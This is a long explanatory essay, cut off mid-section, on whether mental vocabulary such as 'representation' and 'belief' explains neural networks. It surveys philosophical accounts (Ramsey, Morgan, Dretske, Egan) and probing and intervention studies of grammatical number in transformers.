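# Whether "representation" and other mental vocabulary can explain modern neural networks

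## What does it mean to say that a neural network represents something?

In the philosophy of mind and in cognitive science, a representation is an inner state that stands for something, can misrepresent it, and guides what a system does because it stands for that thing. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) traces the idea to Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking any of the gold. The modern debate usually starts with the psychologist Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that mental phenomena differ from all others by their "direction toward an object". Suppose a person sees a cab coming and steps out of its way. The cab is in the street and the planning happens inside the person's head, so it is natural to suppose that something in the head stands for the cab. Mainstream cognitive science explains behaviour by such representations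 and the computations that run over them.

Researchers who study neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have adopted this vocabulary. They write that a network "represents" the position on a game board, "believes" one sentence and not another, or "understands" a question. Some critics reply that these words cannot capture what large models do, and that researchers should instead describe how the networks function or how their states change over time. To judge that dispute, we first need to know what using these words commits someone to.

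### A gauge stuck at "full"

A car's fuel gauge can jam at "full" while the tank runs dry, so that a driver who trusts it doesn't stop to refuel. Philosophers call the needle's position the vehicle, which is the physical state that does the representing. Its content is that the tank is full. Its object is the thing the content concerns, which is the fuel in this particular tank. The needle misrepresents because the content does not fit the object.

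Misrepresentation is different from a missing representation or one with an unusual cause. If someone removes a car's fuel gauge, the dashboard no longer represents the fuel level, so it can't misrepresent it. A magnet might pull the gauge's needle to "full" when the tank happens to be full, and the reading would be correct, though only by luck.

A jammed needle carries no information about the fuel, since it would stay in the same place however much was in the tank. It still reads "full", because the gauge's job is to show the fuel level and the driver still relies on it for that. So a state's content cannot simply be whatever the state currently correlates with. Many philosophers put great weight on error for this reason. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes Fred Dretske's view that "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong" helps define the notion of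 representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that many regard this capacity as essential to representing.

The gauge is a poor model for a brain or a network in one respect, because its meaning comes from the engineers who calibrated it and the drivers who read it. Martínez illustrates the difficulty with tree rings. A forester can count them to learn a tree's age, but they represent nothing to the tree, because nothing in the tree reads them. The interesting question about a network is whether any of its states function as representations within the network, and not only for a researcher who has learned to read them. What would make them do so, and what would determine what they represent, has long been disputed.

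### Pictures, maps, sentences and records

People describe inner representations by comparing them to outer ones, such as pictures, maps, sentences and stored records. The choice of comparison matters more than it seems to, because each one leads people to expect different things of inner representations.

If we think of representations as pictures, we expect them to resemble what they represent, as Aristotle did when he compared them to impressions in wax. Hardly any neural states look like what they represent, but they can resemble it in a weaker sense. When an object turns, for example, the internal state may change in a corresponding way. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, notes that philosophers call this preservation of relations "iconic" format and machine-learning researchers call it "equivariance".

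A map's structure must mirror the layout of a town's streets, and a traveller must be able to use that structure to find a route nobody has shown them, but the map need not look like the town. The standard biological example is the "cognitive map" in the hippocampus. Use is the more important condition because, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, one can find structural correspondences almost anywhere, and they matter only if the system's success depends on them. A good map is also consistent, so that two routes to the same corner end at the same point on the map.

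On the sentence model, representations should have parts that recombine. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and Jerry Fodor's "language of thought" hypothesis explains this by supposing that thoughts have parts and a grammar. Martínez gives a related test for having concepts, due to Gareth Evans, which requires that a system able to represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G also be able to represent that *a* is G.

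Finally, describing a representation as a stored record creates the expectation that it will be retrieved. A 2004 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes computational theories as taking cognition to consist of the occurrence, transformation and storage of representations. Applied to language models, the record metaphor suggests that the machine fetches its answers from a huge archive of text. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, which holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a table of all possible exchanges. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models' capacity for this is limited and that they produce text which appears nowhere in their training data. Retrieval can therefore be at most part of how they produce text.

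A neural network's state, a list of several thousand numbers, is not obviously a picture, a map, a sentence or a record. We therefore can't assume that it has the useful properties of maps or sentences. But showing that a network contains no inner sentences is also not enough to show that it contains no representations.

### The transformer in outline

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds a weighted combination of information from other tokens to each token's vector, giving more weight to those that matter in context. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information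 from "class" to the vector for "it".

Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. If *h* is the token's vector as it enters a layer, and *f* is what the layer computes from *h* and the vectors of other tokens, then the layer outputs *h* + *f*. This running sum, which every layer takes as input, is called the residual stream. Activations are the vectors that the layers compute from a given input using the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

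At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a well-trained model assigns most of the probability for the next token to "be". In the first stage of training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that come next. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not much use in conversation, so developers train it further, first on example answers to prompts and then on responses that people have ranked, to make helpful, honest and harmless replies more likely. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

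This outline describes only arithmetic on vectors, with no mention of a game board or the capital of France. Some people conclude that such a system merely predicts tokens and so cannot represent anything, let alone reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. People who reason this way mistake the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does, and they ignore later training, which has other goals. The point is sound, but it leaves the question open, because the fact that a network could have acquired representations while learning to predict well is not evidence that it did.

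### The engineer's word and the philosopher's

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that in machine learning, a representation is simply an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. A 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, one of the papers that defined deep learning, described the whole field as "representation learning". In this sense, neural networks clearly have representations.

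Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels. In the loosest usage, any inner state that carries information about something represents it, so any non-constant function of the data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format the system could readily exploit. The retina, for instance, carries information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes much further processing. In later visual areas, a simple weighted sum can extract it. The strictest usage requires that the system use the state, so that changing the state would change what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues decline to rank these usages as more or less correct, since each suits a different kind of research. That seems fair, because an engineer who wants to compare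 two encodings doesn't need to settle what either of them is about.

But the loosest sense of representation does not allow for error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches to the left for something on the right. We would naturally say that the person's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its states carry just as much information about the scene as they would without the glasses, so by the information measure nothing has gone wrong. The loose sense also fails to pick out a single content. In this sense, a cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once.

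To represent something in the philosopher's sense, a state must also have content definite enough to be correct or incorrect, and must guide behaviour in a way that fits that content. Researchers create confusion when they establish something in the engineer's sense and then draw conclusions that need the philosopher's. Landau and Keren find this in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's group measured whether different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and found that agreement grows as models become larger and better, even between models trained on different kinds of data. They suggested that the models are converging on a single underlying reality. But the measurement compares the geometry of two sets of activations, so it cannot show what any state in either set is about, or what would make it wrong. In a 2026 follow-up,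 Gröger and colleagues found that many of the reported agreements disappeared once they corrected for chance correlations, which are more likely in larger models.

The word "feature" causes a similar confusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for using it both for something inside a model, such as a direction in the space of activations, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. This confuses the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, with the content it represents. Finding out which contents a model represents may not reveal which of its states are the vehicles, or vice versa. Williams and colleagues also suspect that even the loose use of "representation" depends on the strict one, since people presumably call activations "representations"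 because they assume that the activations do some representational work. If that is right, engineers who use the word are often assuming something that nobody has yet tested.

### Parts of the network and the whole model

Representations, as the term is used here, belong to parts of a system, while beliefs, desires, intentions and understanding belong to the whole. A car's fuel gauge represents the level of fuel, for example, but nobody thinks the car believes its tank is full. The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* covers both, placing thoughts and concepts alongside the "subpersonal" representations that cognitive scientists postulate in the mechanisms underlying them. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but it makes it easy to shift from one to the other without noticing.

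The content of a representation does not determine the attitude taken toward it. Williams and colleagues give the example of the proposition that the house is on fire. A person can believe this or intend to make it true, and the two attitudes lead to different actions. A researcher who found the activation pattern that carries this content in a language model would still not know whether the model believed it, aimed to make it true, or was merely processing a sentence that a user had typed.

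Some published work moves from finding information in part of a model to describing the whole model in mental terms. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that a classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The experiment concerns information in part of the model, whereas knowing and lying are things a whole agent does. Some philosophers instead ascribe beliefs to a model because its conversation is coherent and seems to have a purpose, without looking inside. Evidence about the parts therefore doesn't settle questions about the whole, or vice versa.

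### Three strengths of the critics' claim

The claim that mental vocabulary cannot explain neural networks can mean at least three things. Each version can be about either the representations in a network's parts or the beliefs of the network as a whole, and a person may well accept it for one and reject it for the other.

The boldest criticism is that these networks contain no representations. Some cognitive scientists already explain some human behavior in a similar way. A fielder could catch a ball by computing where it will land but, as Martínez recounts, could also run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, which requires no inner estimate of the landing point. Language models may manage in some comparable way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) comes close to this view. It argues that a system can master the statistical patterns of language,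 and match human usage in most respects, without acquiring representations in the strong sense, but it does not try to prove that present models lack them. Because the criticism denies that there are any representations in these networks, a single well-supported counterexample would refute it. It is also trivially false in the engineer's sense of "representation", so a critic who makes it has to say which sense they mean.

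A claim of idleness grants that there may be representations and denies that saying so explains anything. *Representation Reconsidered*, a 2007 book by the philosopher William Ramsey, has an apt image for it. Astronomers had supposed that solid spheres held the stars in place as they wheeled around the Earth. Copernicus set the Earth turning instead, which left the stars with no motion for the spheres to govern, and he kept the spheres anyway. The best-known argument of this type is Frances Egan's, about the brain. As *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) reports it, the mathematical function that a neural structure computes is enough to explain the capacity in question, while talk of content has only heuristic uses, such as linking the theory to what its readers wanted to know. In the *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan adds that the very same kind of state might have had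 a different content, or none. (She does leave content a job, so "explains nothing" is blunter than her view.)

The fuel gauge illustrates the disagreement over whether content explains anything. A mechanic can explain the needle's position by the float, the wiring and a corroded contact without using the word "full". Realists about content reply that this leaves out why a sensible driver ended up stranded, which was that the gauge was *wrong*. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, rely on explanations of this kind. They argue that misrepresentation accounts for certain failures of action, and that without it nobody could learn from mistakes. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* also defends content as a real part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience. Egan's side can answer that the needle, the tank and the driver's habits already explain why the driver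 was stranded, and that "wrong" is a convenient summary of the three. The two sides still dispute whether the summary adds anything, such as a prediction about a different car, with a digital display and no needle, that strands its driver in the same way.

The mildest criticism is that the vocabulary explains part of what the models do and misdescribes the rest. For example, researchers studied a small transformer trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they altered the state of a square there, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This seems to support saying that the model has a map of the board. But later work, which Millière and Buckner review, suggests that the model relies on a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, and we would expect a map to be more consistent. "Belief"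 may mislead in a similar way if a model's answer changes when the user rewords the question, since people who believe something mostly stick to it when the phrasing changes. A critic of this kind has to show which of the expectations that come with these words fail, and how often, but can accept that the words sometimes work.

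## What must an inner state do to count as a representation?

In *Demands on a representational theory* (2007), the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey argues that "representation", like "pump", names something by the job it does. A biologist who says that an organ contains a pump has to explain how it pumps. If it only soaks up a chemical, it is a sponge rather than a pump. Similarly, anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain, in mechanical or computational terms, how the state serves as a representation inside the system, and how that role differs from being just another link in a chain of causes. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

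How a state works as a representation is a separate question from where its content comes from. A compass needle is about north because its position depends on magnetic north. To explain how the compass works as a representation, we have to mention the hiker who reads the needle and turns left. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly and have no idea what a compass is for. Ramsey thinks philosophers have often mistaken a theory of content for a complete theory of representation.

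The hiker also poses a problem, because a compass, like a fuel gauge, needs a person to read it. If we put a little reader inside a brain or a network, we have to explain how that reader understands what it reads, and so on without end. But if we drop the reader and settle for a simpler condition, we may find representations everywhere. The AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for some process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. By this definition, a cold beer can designate Ramsey's last meal because, as he points out, what his digestion does after taking in the beer depends on what he ate earlier.

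Ramsey argues that "representation" can't mean whatever a theory needs it to mean, even as a technical term. He imagines a theory of disease whose author uses the word for viruses and bacteria. These explain the illness, but nothing in the explanation depends on their standing for anything, so it would be silly to call the theory representational. The label would also mislead people into expecting what normally comes with representations, such as the possibility of error.

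Ramsey asks whether describing a system as representing things brings some explanatory benefit, and he admits that this is a judgment call. Asking whether we *can* or *must* describe it that way doesn't help, because we can attribute beliefs even to a rock, and we could always describe the system in the language of physics instead.

### Calculators and maps

Ramsey finds four notions of representation in cognitive science and thinks two of them meet the challenge. Both belong to the classical computational theory of cognition, which holds that the mind works by manipulating symbols, much as a conventional computer program does.

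A calculator that multiplies by repeated addition illustrates the input-output notion. To explain how it gets from 4 × 3 to 12, we say that one part adds 4 to a running total three times. But that part is an adder only if its inputs and outputs stand for numbers. Otherwise it is just a circuit that turns some voltages into others. So a theory that explains a large computation by smaller ones inside it needs inner states that represent the inputs and outputs of the smaller ones. Morgan (2013) objects in *Representations gone mental* that we break a task down precisely to reach parts that no longer deal with what the task is about. That objection seems stronger for recognising a face than for arithmetic, where the parts work with numbers just as the whole does.

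On the structural notion, a state represents by serving as part of an inner model that shares the structure of what it models. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could use it to try out actions before risking them. Artiga (2024) explains in *Understanding Structural Representations* that much of the notion's appeal comes from maps. Everyone agrees that maps represent, so a mechanism that a brain uses the way a traveller uses a map should count as a representation too.

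Ramsey's own example is a toy car, which has no mind. The car has to get round an S-shaped bend, and it has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a small rudder moves along the groove and turns the front wheels. The car stays on the road because the groove and the road have the same shape. The groove stands in for the road without anyone having to read it.

### Firing pins and know-how

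Another of Ramsey's cars has a rod instead of a groove. When the wall of the track pushes the rod inwards, the steering wheel turns the opposite way, so this car also gets round the bend. The rod's position reliably varies with the wall's, and on what Ramsey calls the receptor notion, that is enough for the rod to represent the wall. Neuroscientists often seem to have this notion in mind. In 1959, for example, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that respond most strongly to small, dark, moving dots, and described them as bug detectors.

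Ramsey's verdict is that a state which does no more than this is a relay. His best-known example is the firing pin of a gun. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out the reasoning in terms of probability. Roughly, a state V indicates a condition T if

P(T | V) > P(T)

which means that T is more likely given V than it would otherwise be. If the pin is touching the bullet, it is more likely that someone has pulled the trigger, so the pin indicates the state of the trigger. But it would be odd to say that the pin represents the trigger.

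Fred Dretske tried to turn indication into representation by adding a history. On his view, a state represents T if evolution, learning or a designer gave the state its role in the system *because* it indicates T. This excludes many indicators, such as a window broken by a stone. It doesn't exclude a gun's firing pin, which is there because it moves when the trigger does. Ramsey also imagines someone who plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. The planter relies on the shadow's dependence on the sun's position, but only to keep cool. Someone who told the time by the same shadow would be using it as a representation. So one can use a thing because it depends on something else without using it to learn about that other thing.

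The tacit notion doesn't pick out any particular state. Take a network that has learned to pronounce written English. No single connection in it contains the rule that the "e" in "cake" is silent, yet the network gets such words right, and people say that its weights encode knowledge of the rule. Ramsey thinks they are mistaking a disposition for a representation. The weights cause the network's behavior much as the shape of a hinge causes a door to swing, and nobody supposes that the hinge encodes instructions for swinging. Morgan answers that Ramsey expects representations to be too explicit. Even a conventional computer may scatter a symbol across its memory, and the pieces make up that symbol only because of how the processor reads them.

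### How a theory could lose its representations unnoticed

In the mid-1980s Ramsey was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, where researchers were developing connectionism, which explains mental capacities with neural networks instead of symbols and rules. In the preface to *Representation Reconsidered* he recalls asking how the networks' nodes and connections were supposed to work as representations. He often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" He came to think that the nodes and connections could be acting as relays.

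A typical network of the time had a layer of input units, a layer of output units and one or more hidden layers between them. Researchers used the receptor notion when they said that a pattern of activity in a hidden layer represented a certain kind of thing because it appeared whenever the network received input of that kind. They used the tacit notion when they said that the weights stored what the network knew. If Ramsey is right that neither of these amounts to representing, and if the models contained nothing else that did, then theories built on the models had no representations in them, even if researchers said they did.

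Ramsey argues that the word "representation" had become so loose that researchers failed to notice when their explanations stopped using representations. He asks readers to imagine a purely mechanical explanation of some mental capacity. It would presumably mention inner states that respond to particular inputs and an architecture that produces the right outputs. But under the receptor and tacit notions of representation, this would count as a representational theory. Scientists could therefore stop using representations in their explanations and still have no reason to stop using the word.

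Some behaviourists, such as Clark Hull, put inner states between stimulus and response, and Ramsey thinks these played much the same role as many later "representations". If beliefs and desires are representations, and the correct theory of the mind has no representations in it, then there are no beliefs or desires. In the discussion under Gualtiero Piccinini's review, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Ramsey says he endorses only the conditional claim that if connectionist models of this sort are correct, beliefs don't exist. He adds that some readers may find that conclusion so crazy that they reject the models instead. He also says he is trying to defend the idea of representation against a "creeping deflationism" in which people find representations in virtually everything.

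### Did the networks have maps after all?

Ramsey's conclusion depends on the claim that networks rarely contain structural representations, which several philosophers, whose evidence Morgan reviews, have denied. In 2009 Garzón and Rodriguez pointed out that in a trained network, the distances between hidden-layer patterns reflect relations among the things the network has learned to classify. In a network that sorts animals, the patterns for dogs and wolves might lie closer together than those for dogs and herring. Oron Shagrir cites models of eye-movement control in which a network of neurons settles into a stable state that can lie anywhere along a line, and its position on the line tracks where the eyes are pointing. Ramsey allows that a few network theories use inner models, but regards them as exceptions. Morgan replies that theories like the one Shagrir cites are about as central to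 neuroscience as any.

Ramsey could still object to the evidence from distances between patterns, though, because the researcher may be the only one using those distances, not the network. The eye-movement case is better evidence because the state's position on the line helps explain how the brain controls the eyes.

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, challenges the idea that talk of representation adds nothing to theories that describe cells as receptors. Ramsey accepts that classical theories involve representations because they explain an agent's success in the world by its reasoning with an inner model, and that success would be mysterious if the model did not represent the world. Sprevak finds the same kind of explanation throughout neuroscience. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and the animal draws useful conclusions from their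 activity because that activity stands for edges in front of it. Sprevak grants that being a receptor doesn't make a cell a representation. Being a receptor may still determine *what* the cell represents, but the cell counts as a representation because of its part in explaining successful behaviour.

This is perhaps the most damaging reply to Ramsey, because it accepts his standard and holds that the newer theories meet it. It relies on the claim that later processes use a cell's activity as a surrogate for an edge. Sprevak says this is typical of the receptors neuroscientists posit, but someone has to check it for each system.

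### Plants that expect the sunrise

Morgan's more radical objection is that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. Morgan first defines "shared structure" precisely. A mapping φ from one set of things to another is a homomorphism if it preserves the relations among them, so that whenever a relation R holds between a and b, a corresponding relation S holds between φ(a) and φ(b). In a car's fuel gauge, φ takes each level of fuel to a position of the needle, R is "more fuel than", and S is "further towards full than". Such mappings turn up almost anywhere (a subway map might share its structure with some of a passenger's neurons), so Morgan adopts two further conditions from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. Changes in the thing represented must cause changes in the inner structure, and the inner structure must guide behaviour towards that thing.

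But receptors can meet all these conditions. In fruit flies, temperature causes activity in certain neurons that varies in proportion to it, so the order of activity levels preserves the order of temperatures, and this activity steers the fly away from extreme heat. Even a car's oil light, which is only on or off, preserves the difference between enough oil and too little. It makes fewer distinctions than a fuel gauge, but it is still a measuring instrument. If someone can use a tree's shadow merely for shade, that is as much a problem for structural representations as for receptors, because the length of the shadow is homomorphic to the height of the sun.

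Morgan also finds structural representations in things without minds. Almost all organisms, including plants, have a circadian clock, a biochemical cycle of roughly 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. Gallistel says these clocks represent the day-night cycle. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days without sunlight. It seems to be using a representation in the absence of its object, which philosophers have often thought is what sets real thinking apart. Ramsey, whose toy car is also mindless, told Morgan that plant clocks might count as representations. Morgan concludes that the structural notion can't explain what is special about the representations involved in memory, planning and imagination, and that we need a richer one. He doesn't conclude that there are no mental representations.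 The brain's feature detectors seem to become active when people merely imagine a scene, so receptors may be part of how imagination works.

Facchin accepts a similar premise but draws the opposite conclusion. Facchin argues that even the most demanding account of structural representation, which Facchin attributes to Paweł Gładziejewski, fits some receptors. Since receptors are mere relays, structural representations defined this way must be mere relays too. So even if Morgan is right that receptors and structural representations are the same, that alone doesn't tell us whether both count as representations or neither does.

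There is also some reason to doubt that they are the same. Suppose workmen re-lay the road in Ramsey's example with a different bend. The groove stays as it was, so the car runs into the ditch. This fits poorly with Gallistel's account, on which changes in the road should cause changes in the groove. The car with the rod, however, would respond to the new wall as soon as the rod touched it. Because the groove does not depend on the road from moment to moment, it can guide a car round a bend the car has not yet reached, but it can also be out of date. Morgan's definition does not take this difference into account, though it may be most of what people have in mind when they contrast a map with a trigger.

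### In defence of receptors

Other philosophers think Ramsey was wrong about receptors. Piccinini breaks Ramsey's argument into ten steps and accepts only one of the premises, that tacit "representations" are not genuine. He thinks something like Dretske's notion is probably the best foundation for a full theory of representation, and that input-output states and models need its support. He also doubts that anyone has to choose between classical and connectionist theories. If connectionism just means that neurons and their connections explain cognition, nobody should deny it, and a mind that manipulates symbols would be one way of organising neurons.

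In the discussion under the review, Eric Thomson gives the example of a honeybee flying home to perform the dance that shows other bees where the nectar is. It is hard to believe that nothing in the bee represents the nectar's location. But the nectar is now far behind, and the bee's inner state will guide a dance that hasn't started. The state is more like Ramsey's groove than a firing pin, so the example may be a better defence of representation than of receptors.

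In other work, Artiga argues that detectors in animals, plants and even bacteria are genuine representations. One case he discusses is the Venus flytrap, which closes when an insect touches the hairs on its leaves.

Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, seeks an account that counts states in a frog, but not a gun's firing pin, as representations. Scientists don't say that firing pins represent triggers, so they can't be using the bare receptor notion. Akagi suggests that they ascribe representations only to things they see as organisms, in the sense of having goals, behaviour that promotes those goals, and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. A state represents a condition if the condition reliably causes it and the state has a function in one of those mechanisms. Frogs easily qualify as organisms in this sense, but guns don't, because it is hard to see a gun as having goals of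 its own. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans around an MIT laboratory, is a borderline case, and people are correspondingly unsure whether it represents the cans. On this account, calling edge-detecting cells representations of edges distinguishes the activity that serves the animal's goals, finding boundaries, from other things the cells do, such as consuming glucose.

*Representation Re-construed* gives a plausible description of when scientists ascribe representations, but it leaves open when they are right to do so. That gap is serious for a chatbot, because people who readily see it as having goals will be inclined to find representations in it, other people won't, and neither group will have learned anything about how it works.

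### What a language model would have to show

Ramsey was writing ten years before the first transformer, so his verdict on older networks doesn't automatically apply to language models, but his challenge does. Researchers can show that a state in the network correlates with some property of the input, and that changing the state changes the output. Even together, these findings don't meet the challenge, because the same is true of a gun's firing pin, which is only a relay. The pin moves when the trigger is pulled, and filing it down stops the gun from firing.

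A correlation can also mislead researchers about what a state is for. In a case Morgan describes, Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network in 1988 to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded very much like the cells in the visual cortex called edge detectors. But the two researchers found that these units were helping to extract the curvature of surfaces, which they could learn only by examining what the units did in the rest of the network.

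Suppose a language model reads a story in which Anna puts her keys in a desk drawer, and then answers questions about it. Some state might carry the keys' location long after the sentence that produced it, and many different answers might depend on that state, such as where Anna should look or what she would lose if someone stole the desk. If altering the state changed all those answers in the way they should change if the keys were somewhere else, the model would be using the state as a stand-in for the keys' location. It would also be using it for purposes that nothing had fixed in advance, unlike a firing pin, which only ever does one thing. Ward (2026) defends a related condition for states that direct behaviour: such a state is a representation only if it can occur without particular behaviours.

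Ramsey would still ask what we gain by saying that the state represents the keys as being in the drawer, when we could just list its effects. We might gain the ability to predict how the model will answer questions nobody has asked yet, and what mistakes it will make. If the state has the wrong location, the model should send Anna to the same wrong place however the user words the question. If the mistakes are instead scattered, with the keys in the drawer for one question and in a coat pocket for the next, researchers would still need the list of effects, and calling the state a representation would add nothing to it. Even if the predictions succeed, there is a further dispute about whether they show that the content is really in the network or only that it is a useful gloss.

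## How are claims about representation in language models tested, and what have the tests found?

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three conditions that many philosophers accept into experiments on language models. On this proposal, activations represent a property of a text if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to do its task, and the activations can misrepresent it. Harding offers these conditions as part of a theory of representation, not a complete one. They apply to parts of a model, not to the model as a whole.

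Grammatical number is a good test case because everyone agrees on the right answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" comes just before it. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it pulls speakers towards the wrong verb. Language models usually get such sentences right, and Millière and Buckner report that they can do so even after training only on text in which every subject is next to its verb. But a model could choose the right verb in several ways, so researchers have to look inside it to find out which one it uses.

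### Can a probe read the number?

To find out whether a model's activations carry information about the grammatical number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural), researchers run the model on thousands of sentences, save its activations at one layer, and label each activation with that number. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation alone, and test it on new sentences.

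Harding states what a good probe shows in terms of mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the subject's grammatical number, singular or plural, and h is the activation. H(Z) measures how uncertain we are about the number before we see the activation, and H(Z | h) measures how uncertain we are afterwards. The probe's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts, can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is one bit, so a loss of 0.1 bits means the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about number.

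A successful probe shows only that the activations at that layer still contain information about grammatical number. A transformer's activations preserve almost everything in the input, including the "s" on "keys", so a powerful enough probe could work out the number itself. Researchers therefore prefer weak probes, usually linear ones, which only take a weighted sum of the activation's values. They may also give each word an arbitrary label and check that the same kind of probe can't learn those labels, which it could do only by memorising them.

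Even a weak probe may detect information that the model does not use. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M, a small language model, have no effect on the verb.

### Removing the number and reversing it

Harding suggests testing whether a model uses the information by deliberately changing the activation. This intervention should reduce the information about grammatical number and leave everything else alone. If the model uses that information, its output should then get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose that after "The man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without the information about number, it should give them about 50% each. If it switched to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 ratio, the output might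 count as worse, but the intervention would have changed the tense and left the number intact.

Interventions are hard to confine to one property because a single activation carries information about many. An intervention aimed at grammatical number might also disrupt information about which noun is the subject. The model would then get the verb wrong, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the error to the loss of number information. Harding proposes training probes for other properties too and checking that their answers barely change after the intervention. Researchers can't do this for every property, so the evidence is always a matter of degree.

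Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, went further and tried to reverse the number. They worked on BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words and can use the text on both sides of the gap. They first trained a series of linear probes to find directions in the space of activations that separate singular subjects from plural ones. Then they changed each activation h to

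h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ)

where b₁ to bₖ are the directions and λ₁ to λₖ measure how far h lies along each of them. If α is 1, this sets those coordinates to zero, which should erase the number and leave BERT guessing. If α is 2, it turns them into their mirror image, which should make BERT treat a singular subject as plural and get nearly every verb wrong.

When the researchers changed the activations for every word at the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. This is far worse than guessing, so the change did more than just damage the model. They used eight directions and set α to 5, which flips the sign of each coordinate and makes it four times as large. The altered activations may therefore have been more extreme than any BERT produces on its own, although smaller values of α had a similar but weaker effect.

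Hao and Linzen also looked for side effects. Changing the same directions for words other than nouns and verbs did not affect how well BERT predicted those words. Changing eight random directions instead made its perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts, about 53 times higher on average. This is good evidence that the directions are specific to grammatical number.

The BERT experiments also show why it's hard to prove that a model doesn't use a piece of information. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" indicates that the main subject is singular, and reversing the number there in the early layers made nearly all the verbs wrong. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also indicates the number, and reversing it at "author" alone had no effect. Someone who had tried only sentences with "admires" might have concluded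 that BERT doesn't use the number of "author". In the top three layers, directions found at the subject's position also had no effect. By then the information had moved to the position of the missing verb. When Hao and Linzen looked for the directions there and reversed the number, accuracy fell to 7.6%.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found similar results in newer models using sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. When they removed the plural features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park", Pythia-70M continued with singular verbs such as "is" and "has", and the opposite change produced plural verbs. Results were similar for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, which are much larger. The singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks only the plural and treats a noun without the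 mark as singular. If so, removing the plural mark from "keys" gives the model the wrong number for the noun rather than no number at all.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). It looks for a direction along which small changes to the activation shift the balance between singular and plural verbs, instead of training a probe. It then reflects the activation across that direction while the model generates text freely. A direction chosen this way will almost certainly affect the verb, but a further test is needed to tell whether it encodes the subject's number or only whether the model will produce a plural verb. All these models are also open and far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

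### Do wrong verbs come from wrong values?

Under Harding's error test, an activation misrepresents the subject's grammatical number if correcting only that information would improve the output in the expected way. A model might write "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" because the activation lacks information about the subject's number, or because later layers mishandle correct information. The activation misrepresents the keys only if it encodes them as singular.

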